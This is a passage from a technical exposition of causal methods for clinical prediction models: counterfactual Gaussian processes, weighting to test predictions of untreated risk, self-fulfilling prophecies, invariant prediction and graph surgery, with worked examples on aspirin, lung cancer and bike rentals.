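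- The event model, λ*(t) p*(z_y, z_a | t), covers when the next entry occurs and whether it contains a measurement (z_y), a treatment (z_a) or both.
- The outcome model, p*(y | t, z_y), is the Gaussian process. It covers the value of a measurement, given earlier values and treatments.
- The action model, p*(a | y, t, z_a), covers which treatment staff choose, given the history and any measurement just taken.

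Training maximises what Schulam and Saria call the adjusted likelihood. For one patient with n entries over a period of length τ, its logarithm is

Σ_j log p*(y_j | t_j, z_yj) + Σ_j log[λ*(t_j) p*(a_j, z_yj, z_aj | t_j, y_j)] − ∫₀^τ λ*(s) ds

The first sum is high when the curve passes close to the measured values. The second is high when the model gives a high probability to the times and treatments that staff chose. The integral is the number of entries the model expects, which penalises a model that expects entries where there were none. If the outcome model shares no parameters with the other two, a developer can fit it separately using the first sum. The CGP then differs from an ordinary model by treating each treatment as a known cause of the later curve, instead of averaging over whatever treatments followed.

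The outcome model makes correct counterfactual predictions under consistency and two further assumptions. The first, continuous-time no unmeasured confounding, is that the timing and choice of treatments may depend on the recorded history but on nothing else that predicts the patient's future. It fails if a doctor treats a patient for looking pale and doesn't record the paleness. The second, non-informative measurement times, is that, given the history, the values staff record at a given time have the same distribution as the values they would have found by measuring everyone at that time. It fails if a nurse takes blood because a patient suddenly seems worse. No statistical test can confirm these assumptions from the records.

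### How the predictions moved when the training policy changed

To test the CGP, Schulam and Saria simulated patients over 24 hours. Each patient had a severity marker, where high values meant good health. The marker declined, declined and then levelled off, or stayed stable, and these three courses were equally common. A treatment raised the marker by a fixed amount for two hours. At hour 12, the models predicted the marker at hour 24 if staff gave no more treatment. The ordinary model used for comparison was a Gaussian process of the same form, but its training averaged over later treatments.

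The training data came from three treatment policies. In regime A, a patient was more likely to get treatment if the marker had been low over the previous two hours, and in regime B if it had been high. Both policies used only recorded measurements, so the assumptions held. Every model was tested on the same patients. Risk scores are on a scale from 0 to 1. In the table, "shift" is the average difference between a patient's risk score and the score from the same type of model trained in regime A.

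| Training data | Ordinary model: shift | Ordinary model: AUC | CGP: shift | CGP: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime A | 0 | 0.853 | 0 | 0.872 |
| Regime B | 0.083 | 0.832 | 0.001 | 0.872 |
| Regime C | 0.162 | 0.806 | 0.128 | 0.829 |

The CGP's scores for the same patients hardly changed between regimes A and B, while the ordinary model's scores changed by about eight points out of 100, only because the doctors in the training data had behaved differently.

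Regime C was built to violate the assumptions. According to the paper's supplement, it multiplied regime A's treatment probability by 0.2, 0.9 or 0.5, depending on which of the three courses the patient was on. The course predicts the patient's future but does not appear in the records, so this policy breaks the assumption of continuous-time no unmeasured confounding. The assumption about measurement times still held because those times were random in all three regimes. The CGP kept the higher AUC, but its ranking of patients changed more between regimes A and C than the ordinary model's did, with a rank correlation of 0.562 against 0.640. A counterfactual model with a hidden confounder can therefore be about as unstable as the model it replaces.

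The simulation favours both models in one respect, because its data came from a mixture of three Gaussian processes, the form both models assume. It also tests only one counterfactual, no further treatment. A referee who reviewed the submitted version for NIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, asked for predictions under several options, such as drug A, drug B or neither (NIPS, 2017).

Schulam and Saria also fitted the CGP to the intensive-care records of 428 patients with abnormal levels of creatinine, a waste product that dialysis removes when the kidneys cannot. One patient had improved with dialysis about once a day, and the model predicted no further improvement if the dialysis had stopped early. Another had gone without treatment for the last 100 hours and had not improved, and the model predicted improvement under daily dialysis. Both predictions are plausible, but they could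 only be assessed qualitatively because nobody observed either patient under the alternative treatment.

The researchers could measure errors only for the treatments that patients received. Over 24 hours, the mean absolute error was 0.39, and it was 0.07 higher for a version of the model without treatment effects. Including treatment effects therefore helped predict the recorded values, but this does not show that the estimated effects are causal, because a confounded effect can also improve such predictions.

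### Heart risk over repeated visits

*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses trial results for the treatment effect instead of estimating it from the records. The records cover 4 million people in the United Kingdom, half for development and half for evaluation. The paper's running example, Jane, is a 65-year-old with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. An ordinary model puts her ten-year cardiovascular risk at 17.68% with blood pressure medication and 15.32% without, so the medication appears to raise her risk, a reversal like the one in PREDICT.

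One remedy is to fix the medication's coefficient at a value from randomised trials and fit the rest of the model around it. Jane's risk is then 12.79% with medication and 17.25% without, which is the right order. But if she starts the medication and returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120, the same model gives 11.05% with medication and 14.96% without. It counts the benefit twice, once through the medication's coefficient and again through the lower blood pressure that the medication produced.

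Sperrin and colleagues avoid this by using what blood pressure would be without medication. In practice, they use the last value before treatment began. Jane's risks are then 13.01% and 17.54% at both visits. This method works for one or two drugs but becomes impractical when many treatments affect many risk factors. It also assumes that Jane's untreated blood pressure would not have changed over time.

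The final version uses an ordinary model to predict Jane's risk at her first visit and a separate causal model to adjust that risk for later changes in blood pressure, weight and cholesterol. Her starting risk is 16.88%. It falls to 10.74% if medication brings her blood pressure down to 120, and to 15.20% if a diet lowers her body mass index by five units. The causal model requires a correct graph of how the risk factors affect one another. It also assumes that a given fall in blood pressure has the same benefit whether medication or a diet produces it.

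### Testing predictions when some outcomes are missing

A prediction of untreated risk applies to all patients, but the records contain untreated outcomes only for those who went untreated. In the hypothetical hospital, a model that doesn't use severity is correct to give every patient an untreated risk of 25%. A tester who compares that prediction with the 500 untreated patients will find a death rate of 16% and wrongly conclude that the model overestimates the risk.

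Inverse probability weighting corrects the comparison by counting each untreated patient as 1/P(A = 0 | X) patients, which is 1/0.8 = 1.25 for mild cases and 1/0.2 = 5 for severe ones. Untreated severe cases thus also represent the severe cases who got the drug. The 40 deaths among untreated patients in each severity group then count as 40 × 1.25 + 40 × 5 = 250, or 25% of 1,000.

Boyer and colleagues apply this to measures of accuracy. Let μ(X*) be the model's prediction and e_a(X) the estimated probability of receiving action a. The estimated squared error if everyone received action a is

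(1/n) Σ_i [1(A_i = a) / e_a(X_i)] × (Y_i − μ(X*_i))²

where 1(A_i = a) is 1 for patients who received a and 0 for everyone else. The formula does not require μ to be a good model, so it also works for testing a bad one. It does require the treatment probabilities to be right. An alternative is to model the expected error given X among people who received a, and average that over everyone. A "doubly robust" estimator combines the two and is valid in large samples if either model is correct.

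In a simulation, Boyer and colleagues fitted the same regression in two ways, one that ignored treatment and one weighted to predict untreated outcomes. On the recorded outcomes, the regression that ignored treatment had the lower squared error, 2.9 against 5.5. In an untreated population, its true error was 3.6, while the weighted regression's was 1.0. A developer who tested the models on the recorded outcomes would have chosen the wrong one. Weighted estimates of the errors matched the true values.

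Boyer and colleagues also predicted ten-year cardiovascular risk without statins for 4,149 participants in an American study. The ordinary model's squared error was 0.069 on recorded outcomes. Its estimated error without statins was 0.109 by weighting, 0.086 by modelling the error and 0.090 by the doubly robust method. These three estimates should agree if the models behind them are right, so Boyer and colleagues take the differences as a sign that at least one of those models is wrong. The model trained to predict untreated risk did slightly better than the ordinary model by all three methods.

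In *Prediction under interventions*, Keogh and van Geloven (2023) extend weighting to treatments that people start and stop over several years. To test predictions for "never treated", they follow each person until treatment begins and discard the rest of their record. They then weight each person still under observation by the inverse of the probability of having stayed untreated so far, given that person's history. This probability is a product over visits, so it can become very small and the weights very large. Testers must estimate the probability in the validation data, because doctors there may follow a different treatment policy from those in the training data.

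They applied the method to 43,190 people on the American waiting list for a liver transplant. The average predicted risk of dying, or of leaving the list because of worsening health, within three years was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. Both averages were close to the weighted outcomes, but the models ranked patients much better by their risk without a transplant than by their risk with one. The c-index, a version of AUC for the time until an event, was 0.749 without a transplant and 0.561 with one. The models can therefore help to identify who most urgently needs a liver, but are of little use for predicting who will do well after receiving it.

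Sperrin and colleagues' results show that a model can appear well calibrated on one test and miscalibrated on another. When they adjusted the recorded outcomes using the same trial effects they had built into the two-part model, its predicted risks differed from the observed ones by an average of only 0.1 percentage points. When they applied Keogh and van Geloven's method, the model appeared miscalibrated, in the same direction for men and women. But that test was also unreliable, because a few people had enormous weights and the treatment effects estimated under the same assumptions came out reversed, which suggests that the records lack some important confounders. The first test relies on the imported trial effects being right and the second on the records containing every confounder, so neither shows whether Jane's predicted benefit is real.

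### Trials and hidden confounding

Randomised trials provide a check that does not depend on recorded confounders. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) proposes a benchmark of 9,996 comparisons between groups within real trials. It scores each model against a version that cannot see the treatment:

interventional skill = 1 − (squared error of the full model / squared error of the blind version)

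A score of zero means that knowing the treatment did not improve the predictions. A model can predict patients' outcomes well and still score zero if its accuracy comes from the type of patient or disease. Trials are a limited source of individual predictions because, as van Geloven and colleagues note, they are often small and have strict entry criteria.

An example from outside medicine shows that a dataset can support one causal estimate but not another. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) compares observational estimates of a new software feature's effects with experimental results. Careful analysis recovered the effect on general device performance, but no method recovered the effect on the kind of performance the feature targeted, probably because an unrecorded factor affected only that outcome.

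When no experiment is available, a sensitivity analysis shows how much a hidden confounder of a given strength would change the answer. A model described in *Exploiting independence constraints for efficient estimation of bounds on causal effects* (2026) uses a single parameter, γ. For a binary outcome, γ is the log of an odds ratio that compares the odds of the outcome under a treatment option for people who did not receive that option with the odds for people with the same X who did. If there is no hidden confounding, γ = 0.

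Suppose that doctors in the invented hospital had also preferred to treat frail patients, but nobody recorded frailty. If treated patients would have had twice the odds of dying without the drug that untreated patients of the same severity had, γ = log 2. Among severe cases, untreated patients had a 40% risk, so treated patients would have had a 57% risk without the drug. Since 80% of severe cases got the drug, the untreated risk for the whole group is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 57% ≈ 54%. For mild cases, of whom only 20% got the drug, the risk rises from 10% to just under 12%. The overall untreated risk is then about 33% instead of 25%. With half the odds, it is about 19%. The range is wider for severe cases because the records contain few untreated patients in that group.

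*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) recommends reporting such ranges for a model's accuracy as well as for its predicted risks. The data cannot determine γ, so someone who knows how doctors make these decisions has to judge which values are plausible.

### When a prediction changes the decision

An accurate model can make patients worse off if doctors act on its predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer because of the side effects. The hospital trains a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth and reserves radiotherapy for patients with a good prognosis, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond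 better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would have benefited.

The model's AUC can go up as a result. In an invented example, half the patients have slow tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with radiotherapy but only 20% without. The model's AUC is 0.65 when everyone receives radiotherapy and 0.75 under the new rule, because the two groups' survival rates are further apart. A hospital that monitors only AUC will see an improvement, even though 20 more of every 100 patients with fast tumours die within six months.

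Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUC indicates harm. They assume one binary feature, a past policy that treated everyone or no one, and a new policy that treats patients above a threshold.

| New policy | Old policy | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat those with a poor prognosis | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat those with a poor prognosis | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
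| Treat those with a good prognosis | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat those with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The first row of the table includes the common case of a preventive drug for high-risk patients. If the drug works, these patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's and AUC falls, so a hospital might withdraw a model that was saving lives. In numerical experiments, harmful policies appeared even with ordinary treatment effects, and some of these policies raised AUC by more than 0.1. The table's rules may not hold in hospitals where past treatment varied between patients, as it usually does.

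Calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risks, is no better a sign of success. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then for every type of patient either the treatment did not change or the change had no effect. The same predictions match the outcomes under both treatment policies, so the outcomes must be the same. A model that changes outcomes by changing treatment loses its calibration whether it helps or harms patients, so the loss alone does not show which it did.

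Predictions of P(Y(a) | X) avoid part of this problem. For fast tumours, the hospital would have seen survival of 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without, and for slow tumours 70% either way. These figures support the opposite decision, and they remain correct when the treatment policy changes, as long as tumours still respond to treatment in the same way. But they become harder to check. If doctors treat everyone above a risk threshold, there are no longer any untreated high-risk patients to weight, so overlap fails for the group that matters most.

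To find out whether a model helps patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which randomly chosen caregivers can use the model and others cannot. The trial compares their patients' outcomes, not predictive accuracy. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is easier, but other policies may have changed at the same time.

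## Train a predictor that ignores the mechanisms expected to change

Many predictions do not involve a choice of treatment. A doctor who suspects lung cancer wants to know whether the patient has it now, not how the patient would do with or without aspirin. Past treatment decisions still matter, because a hospital's prescribing habits determine what a patient's aspirin use implies about smoking. A developer who expects these habits to differ between hospitals can either leave out the inputs that depend on them or use graph surgery, which keeps the inputs but removes the prescribing policy from the prediction formula.

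### Choosing stable inputs from a graph

Feature selection here means finding a set of inputs Z for which P(T | Z) is the same in every environment. A developer with a causal graph can use d-separation to check each candidate set. In the aspirin graph, only the empty set meets this condition.

An invented example shows how the other sets fail. Half of all patients smoke. Lung cancer affects 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers. Among patients on aspirin, chest pain occurs in 40% of those with cancer and 10% of those without. Among patients not on aspirin, the rates are 80% and 20%. Two hospitals differ only in how they prescribe aspirin. The first gives it to 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, and the second gives it to 20% of smokers and 80% of non-smokers.

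| What the model knows about the patient | Risk of cancer, first hospital | Risk of cancer, second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% |
| Takes aspirin | 26% | 14% |
| Has chest pain | 47% | 53% |
| Takes aspirin and has chest pain | 58% | 39% |

Taking aspirin is a sign of higher cancer risk at the first hospital and of lower risk at the second. Chest pain is a stronger sign of cancer at the second hospital because fewer of the cancer patients there take aspirin to relieve it. Neither input is stable, so a developer who insists on stable inputs must predict a 20% risk for every patient.

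Some developers of clinical models already use a causal graph to select inputs, and *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes two rules for doing so. Lemmon and colleagues choose from the outcome's Markov blanket, which consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. Once the values of these variables are known, all other variables add no information about the outcome. Piccininni's rule is stricter and allows only the direct causes. The review argues that selecting variables by their causal relation to the outcome makes a model less likely to include ones that vary between settings.

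That is right for direct causes, as long as the outcome's mechanism is stable and the data include all of the outcome's causes. It is less convincing for the Markov blanket, because hospitals may differ in how they measure or treat an effect of the disease. In the aspirin graph, smoking is the only cause of lung cancer and nobody recorded it, so the stricter rule also leaves no inputs.

### Testing for stability across several environments

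A developer who has no graph but has data from several environments, such as hospitals, can test for stability directly. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) test, for every subset of the inputs, whether one regression with the same coefficients and error distribution fits every environment. A fast version of the test fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of its errors between environments. The method discards the subsets that fail and reports only the variables that all the remaining subsets share.

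If the target's own mechanism is the same in every environment, and no hidden variable confounds the target with its causes, the target's direct causes form a stable subset. A test at the 5% level wrongly rejects that subset at most 5% of the time. When the subset passes, it must contain every variable shared by all the subsets that pass, so the method reports no false causes with a probability of at least 95%. It may also report no causes at all, and normally does with data from only one environment, because the empty set passes the test.

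This caution suits finding causes better than prediction. If all the training hospitals were identical, every subset of variables would pass the test and the method would report no variables, although the best predictor would use all of them. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) therefore uses a similar test but keeps the passing subset with the lowest error on held-out training data. This subset can include variables that are not causes.

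They prove that if P(T | Z) is the same in the new environment, a regression on Z has the lowest possible worst-case squared error over all environments that share this relation. The proof pairs each environment with another in which the remaining inputs are noise, unrelated to Z or T. A predictor that relies on those inputs can't do better there than the regression on Z.

A predictor that performs well in the worst case may not perform well on average. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues calculate average performance in a simple case where the unstable input is γT plus noise and γ varies randomly between environments. If γ averages zero, the stable predictor is at least as good as ordinary regression on the pooled data. If the average is not zero, the stable predictor is guaranteed to do better only when γ varies enough, because a relation that changes little is still useful for prediction.

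These results assume that a relation that was stable in training will stay stable in the new environment, which no training data can confirm. Suppose that age affects the risk of a disease and the disease affects a blood test. If the training hospitals differ only in their patients' ages, P(disease | age, test) is the same at all of them, and the search will keep both inputs. The model will fail at a hospital that uses a different testing machine. *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues, 2017) gives an abstract example with this structure. In general, the search can exclude an input only if its relation to the target varied across the training environments.

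Unstable subsets are also more likely to pass when samples are small, because a subset passes whenever the test fails to find a difference between environments. Lowering the significance level towards zero lets more subsets pass, until all of them do and the search usually selects all the inputs. Raising it towards one makes every subset fail, so the method can only predict the average outcome.

With enough data and environments, the search can work well. In simulations with six inputs and 4,000 examples per environment, it matched a regression on the true causes once there were more than five training environments. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also tested it on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, using 160 ordinary samples as one environment and 1,479 samples with a deleted gene as the other. They predicted one gene's activity from ten others, then tested the model on a held-out sample in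 which experimenters had deleted one of the ten.

In 39 cases, the deleted gene was a cause of the target, and ordinary regression on the pooled data did well. In another 269, the deleted gene was strongly correlated with the target but did not cause it, and ordinary regression made large errors more often than the stable predictor. The stable predictor gave reasonable results in both groups. On the School dataset, it performed about as well as regression on the pooled data. The researchers suggest that the dataset's environments may not differ much.

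Magliacane and colleagues use more information about the new environment. Their method is reactive because it requires inputs, though not outcomes, from that environment. They split a predictor's error into transfer bias, which comes from relations that have changed, and incomplete-information bias, which comes from leaving out useful inputs. Their algorithm goes through subsets of the inputs in order of training error, lowest first. For each subset, an automated theorem prover uses the results of independence tests to try to prove that the subset's relation to the outcome is unchanged. The algorithm uses the first subset for which the proof succeeds, and makes no prediction if every proof fails.

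The method made a prediction in 121 of 200 simulated problems with three variables each. Its advantage over ordinary feature selection grew with the size of the shift, and it appeared to do worse when the shift was small. On 1,000 small datasets from mice with single disabled genes, it abstained on 170 and performed about as well as ordinary feature selection on the rest. These tests show that the method can avoid bad transfers when the shift is large, but they provide no evidence of a benefit on real data.

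### Graph surgery on the aspirin example

If no useful set of inputs is stable, Subbaswamy and colleagues change the distribution that the model learns. In the aspirin graph, P(T | A, C) depends on the sum Σ_K P(K) P(T | K) P(A | K), where T is lung cancer, A is aspirin, C is chest pain and K is smoking. Deleting the prescribing policy, P(A | K), leaves Σ_K P(K) P(T | K), which is just P(T), so the new predictor is

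P(T | C, do(A)) ∝ P(T) × P(C | T, A)

The intervention do(A) sets each patient's aspirin use to the value it already has. The model can still account for aspirin relieving chest pain, but it no longer treats a prescription as evidence of smoking.

For a patient with chest pain who takes aspirin, the product is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 with cancer and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 without it, so the estimated risk is 50%. A developer can get these numbers from either hospital's records without knowing who smokes. Of every 1,000 patients at the first hospital, 500 take aspirin. Of those, 130 have cancer, and 52 of the 130 (40%) have chest pain. At the second hospital, 70 of the 500 aspirin takers have cancer, and 28 of the 70 (also 40%) have chest pain. Among aspirin takers without cancer, 10% have chest pain at both hospitals (37 of 370 and 43 of 430). The overall cancer rate is also the same at both.

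The estimate is stable, but it is wrong at both hospitals, where the true risks are 58% and 39%. It would be right at a hospital that prescribed aspirin without regard to smoking. Over all patients in the example, including those not on aspirin, the mean squared errors are:

| Predictor | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model from the first hospital | 0.132 | 0.135 |
| Graph surgery | 0.135 | 0.125 |
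| No inputs | 0.160 | 0.160 |

Surgery loses a little accuracy at the hospital that supplied the data and gains more at the other hospital. It does much better than feature selection, which here can only discard every input. The gain over the ordinary model is modest, even though the two policies are exact opposites, because most of the information in chest pain is stable.

### The general procedure

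Subbaswamy and colleagues' algorithm applies the same idea to any selection diagram:

1. Remove the unrecorded variables from the graph. If one of them causes two recorded variables, join those two with a two-headed arrow.
2. List the mutable variables, M, among those that remain.
3. Intervene on M. This also cuts the arrows from the selection nodes, so the result cannot depend on what differs between environments.
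4. For each subset Z of the other inputs, take P(T | Z, do(M)) as a candidate predictor.
5. Use the ID algorithm to find a formula for each candidate in terms of recorded variables, and drop the candidates that have none.
6. Fit the terms of each formula with any suitable type of model, and rescale the result so that the probabilities of T add up to 1.
7. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss on held-out data from the training environment.

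Step 5 is necessary because a developer may be unable to compute the effect of an intervention from the data when the graph has hidden common causes. A quantity is identifiable if the graph and the distribution of the recorded variables determine it. The ID algorithm, from earlier work in causal inference, finds a formula for any identifiable effect. It sorts the recorded variables into groups connected by two-headed arrows, then tries to remove unwanted variables one at a time. It can remove a variable only if none of that variable's direct effects is in the same group. In the aspirin graph, aspirin is in a group with lung cancer because smoking affects both. Aspirin's only direct effect is chest pain, which is in a group of its own, so the algorithm can remove aspirin and returns P(T) × P(C | T, A).

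Step 1 can change which variables count as mutable. Suppose hospitals also differ in how many of their patients smoke, so the diagram has an arrow from a selection node to smoking. Removing smoking from the graph redirects this arrow to smoking's effects, aspirin and lung cancer, so the target itself becomes mutable. No set of inputs is then stable, not even the empty set, but surgery can still provide a predictor. The algorithm also intervenes on lung cancer, which leaves only P(C | T, A).

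In the numerical example, a patient on aspirin with chest pain would then get a score of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. This is not the patient's risk, because the rescaling treats cancer as if half of patients had it. The ratio of 0.4 to 0.1 means chest pain is four times as likely with cancer as without it. A hospital that knows its own cancer rate among patients on aspirin can therefore multiply the corresponding odds by four to get the patient's odds of cancer. At the second hospital, where the rate is 14%, this gives the correct risk of 39%, but the calculation requires data from the target environment.

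### What the theorems guarantee

Any predictor that the algorithm returns is stable (soundness), and if the algorithm fails, no stable predictor of this kind exists (completeness). Subbaswamy and colleagues also prove that surgery solves every problem that feature selection can solve, and some that feature selection can't. They show that surgery finds the best of all the stable predictors that a developer can use in a new environment without adjustment. The proof is that the algorithm tries them all, and "best" here means having the lowest held-out loss in the training environment.

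Their results on worst-case error are narrower. They concern squared error and a numerical target, and they require the candidate that uses all the non-mutable inputs to be identifiable. Surgery is then optimal in the worst case if its predictor does not depend on the values of the mutable variables. It is also optimal if its predictor equals P(T | W) for some set of inputs W, but in that case feature selection would have been enough.

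A drug that affects an outcome only through its level in the blood meets the second condition. Suppose that doctors' reasons for giving the drug, M, also affect the outcome and are unrecorded, and that prescribing varies between hospitals. No set of inputs is stable. Surgery on M gives

P(T | Z, do(M)) = Σ_m P(T | m, Z) P(m)

where Z is the blood level and m runs over the possible treatments. The result depends on Z but not on the patient's own value of M, and no other predictor has a lower worst-case error. The aspirin predictor meets neither condition, because it depends on whether the patient takes aspirin. The theorems guarantee that it is stable, but not that it has the lowest worst-case error.

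*Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) finds that a predictor built on a subset of the stable variables can have a smaller worst-case loss than one that uses all of them. It gives a condition on the causal graph under which the whole set is optimal, and causal discovery can test whether that condition holds. When it fails, a developer has to look for the subset with the smallest worst-case loss, which need not be the one with the smallest loss on training data.

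All of these guarantees assume that the graph and its selection nodes are correct. They also apply to the exact distributions, so they don't cover errors from fitting the terms to limited data.

### Simulations with a known graph

Subbaswamy and colleagues first tested surgery on simulated data from the aspirin graph, with numerical variables and linear relations. They varied the strength of smoking's effect on aspirin between environments and compared surgery with least-squares regression on pooled data and with Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' search for stable inputs. In each of 500 runs, they trained surgery on 1,000 examples from one environment and the other methods on 10,000 examples from ten. They then tested each model in 100 new environments.

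Surgery was the only method with consistently stable errors. Least squares did better in environments close to the training ones, but its errors grew quickly as environments became less similar. The search for stable inputs should have returned the empty set, but in 70% of runs it kept all the inputs, which made it identical to least squares. Even with ten environments, the statistical test often failed to reject an unstable set.

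In a second simulation, smoking's effect on lung cancer varied instead, so the target was mutable. Surgery was again the only stable method. The search kept all the inputs in 60% of runs and mostly chose the empty set in the others. The empty set did worse than least squares because the target's distribution also changed between environments and the empty set leaves out aspirin and chest pain.

The simulation design favours stable methods. In training, the strength of the varying effect was drawn from a standard normal distribution, so it rarely fell outside −3 to 3, but in the first simulation's test environments it ranged from −100 to 100. Surgery also used the true graph, unlike the other methods. The simulations confirm that the theory works when its assumptions hold, and that an ordinary model can be better if the shift is small.

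### Bike rentals with a guessed graph

The test on real data used the same bike-rental records and guessed graph as before, with temperature, "feels-like" temperature, humidity and wind speed as inputs. In each of two years, the researchers held out one season and trained on the other three. The graph marks every input except feels-like temperature as mutable. Surgery on the three mutable variables gives

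prediction = Σ_t E[rentals | t, humidity, wind, feels-like] × P(t | humidity, wind)

where t runs over possible temperatures. Instead of using the actual temperature, the formula averages over the temperatures that are usual for that humidity and wind speed. The researchers fitted both terms with linear models.

The table shows each method's mean squared error in predicting the square root of the number of rentals.

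| Held-out season | Least squares | Search for stable inputs | Graph surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, season 1 | 20.8 | 42.2 | 20.7 |
| Year 1, season 2 | 23.2 | 29.9 | 23.8 |
| Year 1, season 3 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 29.9 |
| Year 1, season 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| Year 2, season 1 | 32.5 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Year 2, season 2 | 39.3 | 46.1 | 39.5 |
| Year 2, season 3 | 47.7 | 48.2 | 54.8 |
| Year 2, season 4 | 46.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 |

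Surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight cases. Anchor regression, a method for shifts of limited size, had the lowest error, or tied for it, in the other five. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe surgery as competitive. They note that it tended to beat least squares in seasons 3 and 4, where least squares had its largest errors, and attribute this to stability.

The figures support a less favourable reading. Surgery beat least squares in three of those four cases, but in the fourth it had the largest error in the table, 54.8 against 47.7 for least squares. Its average error over the eight cases was also slightly worse, at 34.7 against 33.9. The largest error is only one case, but it is a poor result for a method intended to prevent bad failures.

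There are several possible reasons, and the experiment cannot separate them. The graph may be wrong, or the seasons may differ too little for stability to help. Estimation error probably contributed too. Feels-like temperature closely follows actual temperature, but the formula averages over temperatures while holding the feels-like value fixed. It therefore uses predictions for combinations that rarely occur, such as a hot hour that feels cold, and a linear model can only extrapolate to these. In six of the eight cases, surgery's results also varied more than those of least squares across random samples of the data. In the case where surgery did worst, its standard error was 0.73, against 0.17 for least squares.

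### Larger problems and incomplete graphs

Trying every subset quickly becomes impossible because the number of subsets doubles with each additional input. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues report that their full search took 0.067 seconds with 6 inputs and 1.57 seconds with 10. At the same speed per subset, 30 inputs would take about 19 days. Graph surgery searches only subsets of the non-mutable inputs, but their number still doubles with each such input. It also has to run the ID algorithm on each candidate and fit a model for each identifiable one. Magliacane and colleagues' theorem prover is even slower and could handle only about seven variables on a laptop.

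Developers commonly shorten the search in two ways. One is to use the Lasso, a form of regression that drops weak inputs, and then search only subsets of the inputs that remain. This is safe only if the Lasso keeps every relevant input. The other is a greedy search, which adds or removes one input at a time. It took 1.21 seconds with 30 inputs in a test by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, but it isn't guaranteed to find a stable set. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) uses the theory of NP-hardness to study how hard the problem itself is. Most computer scientists doubt that any NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm, because it would also give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

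A hidden common cause can prevent surgery from using important inputs. The aspirin graph omits that heart disease itself often causes chest pain. If heart disease is unrecorded, it is a hidden common cause of aspirin use and chest pain, so aspirin and its direct effect now belong to the same group. The ID algorithm can no longer find a formula for P(T | C, do(A)), because we cannot tell from the data how much of the difference in chest pain comes from aspirin and how much from heart disease. That leaves only P(T), which is the same 20% for everyone that feature selection gave. Recording heart disease would solve this problem, so collecting another variable may improve a model more than using a better algorithm.

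If a developer overlooks heart disease, the algorithm will return the same formula as before, without warning that P(C | T, A) will change at a hospital that prescribes aspirin to a different share of heart patients.

Learning part of the graph from data, as *I-SPEC* does, reduces reliance on a hand-drawn graph. But all the datasets must contain the same variables, and hospitals often record different ones.

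## Recover lost information with counterfactual versions of the inputs

Feature selection discards an input if any part of its relation to the target is unstable, even if another part would hold at every hospital. In the meningitis example, blood pressure falls because of the infection, which works the same way everywhere, and because of beta blockers, which doctors prescribe according to local habit. Subbaswamy and Saria proposed counterfactual normalization in 2018 to keep the stable part. It replaces the recorded blood pressure with an estimate of what the patient's blood pressure would have been without beta blockers, and predicts from that estimate.

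### Removing inputs and adding them back

The method starts from a causal graph and treats as unstable any path to the target that passes through an unrecorded variable or a node that represents selection into the dataset. In the meningitis graph, the unrecorded variable is smoking, which makes both meningitis and a prescription for beta blockers more likely.

One algorithm finds a stable set of inputs by starting with all the recorded variables and examining active paths from the target, shortest first. Whenever an unstable path ends at an input, the algorithm removes that input. It first removes beta blockers, because of the path meningitis ← smoking → beta blockers. Removing them activates the longer path meningitis ← smoking → beta blockers → blood pressure, so the algorithm removes blood pressure too, and no inputs remain. Subbaswamy and Saria prove that any unstable path opened by removing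 an input is longer than the one just examined, so a single pass is enough.

A second operation, node-splitting, adds a counterfactual version of a removed variable to the graph. The modeller picks some of the variable's recorded causes, here beta blockers, and adds a node for the value the variable would have had without their effects. The other causes now point to the new node, which in turn points to the recorded variable:

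meningitis → untreated blood pressure → recorded blood pressure ← beta blockers

Recorded blood pressure is a collider here. Because it is not an input, it blocks the path from untreated blood pressure to beta blockers and smoking. Meningitis still affects untreated blood pressure.

The final algorithm decides which variables to restore. It takes the removed variables in order, effects before their causes, and applies these rules:

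- If a variable has no active stable path to the target, leave it out.
- If it has no active unstable path, put it back unchanged.
- If all its unstable paths run through recorded causes, add the counterfactual version without the effects of those causes.
- Otherwise, leave it out.

The algorithm considers blood pressure first. Its unstable path runs through beta blockers, which the hospital recorded, so the algorithm adds untreated blood pressure as an input. Beta blockers then have no stable path to meningitis, so the algorithm excludes them. In a larger version of the graph with age and a chronic condition, the final inputs are age and the blood pressure the patient would have had with neither the condition nor the treatment.

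Some variables cannot be recovered this way. Suppose that low blood pressure itself brings people to the hospital, as meningitis does. Both then affect who appears in the data, so the unstable path leaves blood pressure through one of its effects. Subtracting the influence of blood pressure's causes cannot close that path.

### A calculation with blood pressure

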